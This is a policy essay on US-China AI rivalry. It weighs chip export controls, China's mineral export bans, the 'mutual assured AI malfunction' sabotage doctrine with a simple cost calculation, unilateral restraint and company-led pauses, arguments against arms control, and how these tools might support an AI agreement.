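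Despite four years of export controls, Chinese AI models have recently been only about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The article also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it and another fifth from smuggled chips. If this is right, about 45% of China's computing power comes through gaps in the controls, so the six-month lag is weak evidence of what stricter enforcement would achieve.

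Early signs suggest that the November rule matters. Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's models would slow. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a source close to Moonshot, a smaller developer, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. But American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time, which will make the rule's effect hard to isolate.

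The longer-term effect of export controls depends on China's own chip industry. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, and that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei processors. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. These figures are market shares, so the forecast could come true partly because China has fewer foreign chips.

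Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it stops unauthorised rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Growth of China's chip production | American advantage with managed rentals | American advantage with strict enforcement |
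|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference only if Chinese chipmakers do badly, but the controls give them more customers and state support. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long made this objection to the controls. Rhodium considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies most likely, and the record supports this. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

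Export controls also do not slow the country that imposes them. If the main danger is that an American developer loses control of its AI, depriving China of chips gives that developer more time to take precautions but does not require it to take them.

### China's minerals

China's best means of retaliation is its control over minerals. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. China has an even stronger position in rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products.

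In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. China responded in October with broad new export controls on rare earths. At the end of that month both governments agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year, and China also suspended its ban on gallium and the other minerals.

China has since extended its suspension of mineral export controls until 27 January 2027, but still bans sales for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension is short, ending just after the trade truce expires on 10 January, so China can still threaten to reimpose the controls.

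### Leverage or mistrust

The 2025 exchange shows that governments can bargain over export controls, but each side gained only relief from the other's controls. To get limits on AI in return, the United States would have to offer chips that it considers dangerous in Chinese hands, and China would have to want them. But when the United States approved sales of H200 chips, China in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers.

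Controls can also make talks harder. China's commerce ministry complained that the November rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the planned AI dialogue. But Trump and Xi met three days after the rule came out, and the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

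Export controls may do more serious damage by making each side suspicious of the other's proposals. If Washington openly wants to keep China behind, an American offer of equal limits on training can look like another way to do it. American officials could reduce this suspicion by stating the conditions for lifting the controls. If they wait, China will concede less in return for American chips as its own chips improve.

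### Mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dared to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI version, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

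The threatened response would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. It could then covertly interfere with a training run, openly attack the supporting infrastructure and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that major powers are already in roughly this position, since AI projects are easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing enough inspection to show which projects are harmless.

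A simple calculation helps to explain why critics doubt the threat. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival's project will end in the state's own subjugation. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, but would start a war with probability w, and the war would be twice as bad as subjugation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

qs > 2w, which means q > 2w / s.

| Chance that sabotage works (s) | q needed if the risk of war is 10% | q needed if the risk of war is 20% |
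|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 44% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 67% | Never worthwhile |

Hidden projects reduce s. A developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason to build a second cluster in a bunker.

The red line is also unclear. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and no particular training run obviously warrants an attack. A government that waits until q is high may find that s has fallen because the dangerous model already exists, while one that acts early will sometimes attack a project that was no threat.

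Escalation is the remaining problem. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve banks and hospitals, so its owner might treat even a cyber-attack as an act of war. The owner could also mistake an ordinary fire or software fault for sabotage.

Sabotage can delay a nuclear programme, but not reliably. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. AI is a somewhat better target in one respect, because a delay of a few months matters more in a fast race.

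Researchers disagree about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the literature and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They also criticise a later paper by Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could earn that trust.

### Demonstrating restraint

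Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. The proposal does not require the United States to give up its lead or stop developing AI. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because a war to prevent American dominance would be terrible even if the United States won. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

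Restraint can help even if it doesn't fully convince a rival. The rival's fear depends on whether it thinks that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve it, and that American leaders would use that power against it. If the rival gives each of these an 80% chance, given the ones before, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%. In the sabotage example, this would justify an attack with a 60% chance of success and a 10% risk of war. If reassurance halved the chance that American leaders would use the power against the rival to 40%, the combined chance would fall to 26%, below the 33% that the attack requires.

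One method is a costly signal, an action that a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by imitating. For example, a government can "tie its hands" by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

They put more weight on measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, limiting who inside the government can use the most powerful systems, and changing how the United States decides to go to war. Some of these would need new technology. A rival would also need to see that the measures were in place, which brings back the difficulties of inspection.

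Restraint without a treaty has a somewhat encouraging precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. But neither side could inspect the other, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its cuts.

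An informal pause can also end badly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built. It had prepared its tests while talks on a permanent ban continued, and no agreement obliged it to give notice.

### When companies slow down

AI companies began to show some restraint of their own in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capabilities. He returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using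 a new model for research into the capabilities of the next one.

Such a delay gives the company time to improve its safeguards and shows that a commercial developer can withstand one. It may also influence foreign governments more than the company intends. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which developed the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Those military researchers might see a company's restraint the same way.

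But a pause by one company does not necessarily slow its country. If Anthropic waits six weeks and its American competitors do not, China faces nearly the same American frontier as before. If every American developer waited, the country would give up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and China would still be unable to verify the pause or keep it going. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei wants governments to coordinate with China and says any agreement must address the risk of secret violations.

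Rhodium associates Anthropic with the view that the United States can safely slow down only if it slows China as well. This position is coherent for anyone worried about losing the American lead. But Beijing may see an American pause combined with tighter chip controls more as a way to secure that lead than as restraint.

### The case against arms control

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) makes a general argument that would apply to AI. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks Americans wrongly assume their rivals want stability. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the present international order, while Russia and China want to replace it. Their weapons serve that aim, so they will not accept limits that get in its way. Ronald Reagan used to say that countries arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way around.

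Trachtenberg adds that arms control can do harm. He says the Soviet Union cheated while the United States mostly complied, and that hopes for agreement encouraged Washington to put off modernising its forces. The largest build-up of Soviet missiles able to destroy American ones came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which American officials had expected to reduce the need for such weapons. Trachtenberg quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. Britain and France, for example, would keep a nuclear agreement with the United States, but there is no need for one.

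Trachtenberg still favours regular communication with rivals, as long as Washington does not turn it into a negotiation. This is close to the Trump administration's approach to China on AI.

Rivals can benefit from the same limit for different reasons. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. Less than three weeks later, he was in Moscow signing SALT I and the ABM Treaty. Neither government had accepted the other's view of the world, but each wanted to avoid paying for a race in missile defences that it did not expect to win.

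The ABM Treaty limited only defences, so the Soviet build-up does not show that it failed. The Soviet Union would probably have built more if the United States had deployed a nationwide defence.

India and Pakistan are an even clearer exception to Gray's rule. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including after they fought each other in 1999 and 2025. The agreement is undemanding, since neither country has to give up a weapon, but it has lasted between bitter enemies.

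Trachtenberg's argument is strongest where the rivals' aims directly conflict. If China's main aim is to overtake the United States in AI, it will not sign a treaty that keeps it behind, and may cheat on one that doesn't. His argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because even a government that wants to dominate the world has no use for an AI it cannot control. He is also right that an agreement can make a government complacent, which is a reason to continue research and intelligence gathering under a treaty.

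### Combining the tools

An AI agreement would need some of these tools to support it. Export controls would make access to chips a reward for joining. The November rule already lets American officials judge licence applications case by case. They could approve a Chinese company's overseas cluster if the company accepted inspections, which would test a small part of a future agreement without a treaty. This would work only while Chinese companies wanted American chips enough to accept the conditions.

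The same controls would undermine an agreement if Washington kept adding to them whatever China did. Beijing would have no reason to make concessions in exchange for relief it did not expect. Controls also encourage smuggling, and inspectors would later have to find the smuggled chips.

Sabotage is harder to combine with inspections, because a list of declared data centres is also a list of targets. India and Pakistan's agreement suggests a solution. The parties could promise not to attack any declared site that admitted inspectors, but make no such promise about hidden ones. Governments would then have a reason to declare their data centres, and the threat of sabotage would discourage breakout rather than openness. The promise would have to cover cyber-attacks, and each side would have to believe that the other's intelligence services would keep it.

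Restraint is most useful before an agreement. A government could delay a large training run for a fixed period, let outsiders verify the delay, and offer to extend it if its rival did the same. It would lose a few months at most if the rival refused. If the rival accepted, the two governments would soon need written rules on what counted as a training run and how much notice either must give before resuming.
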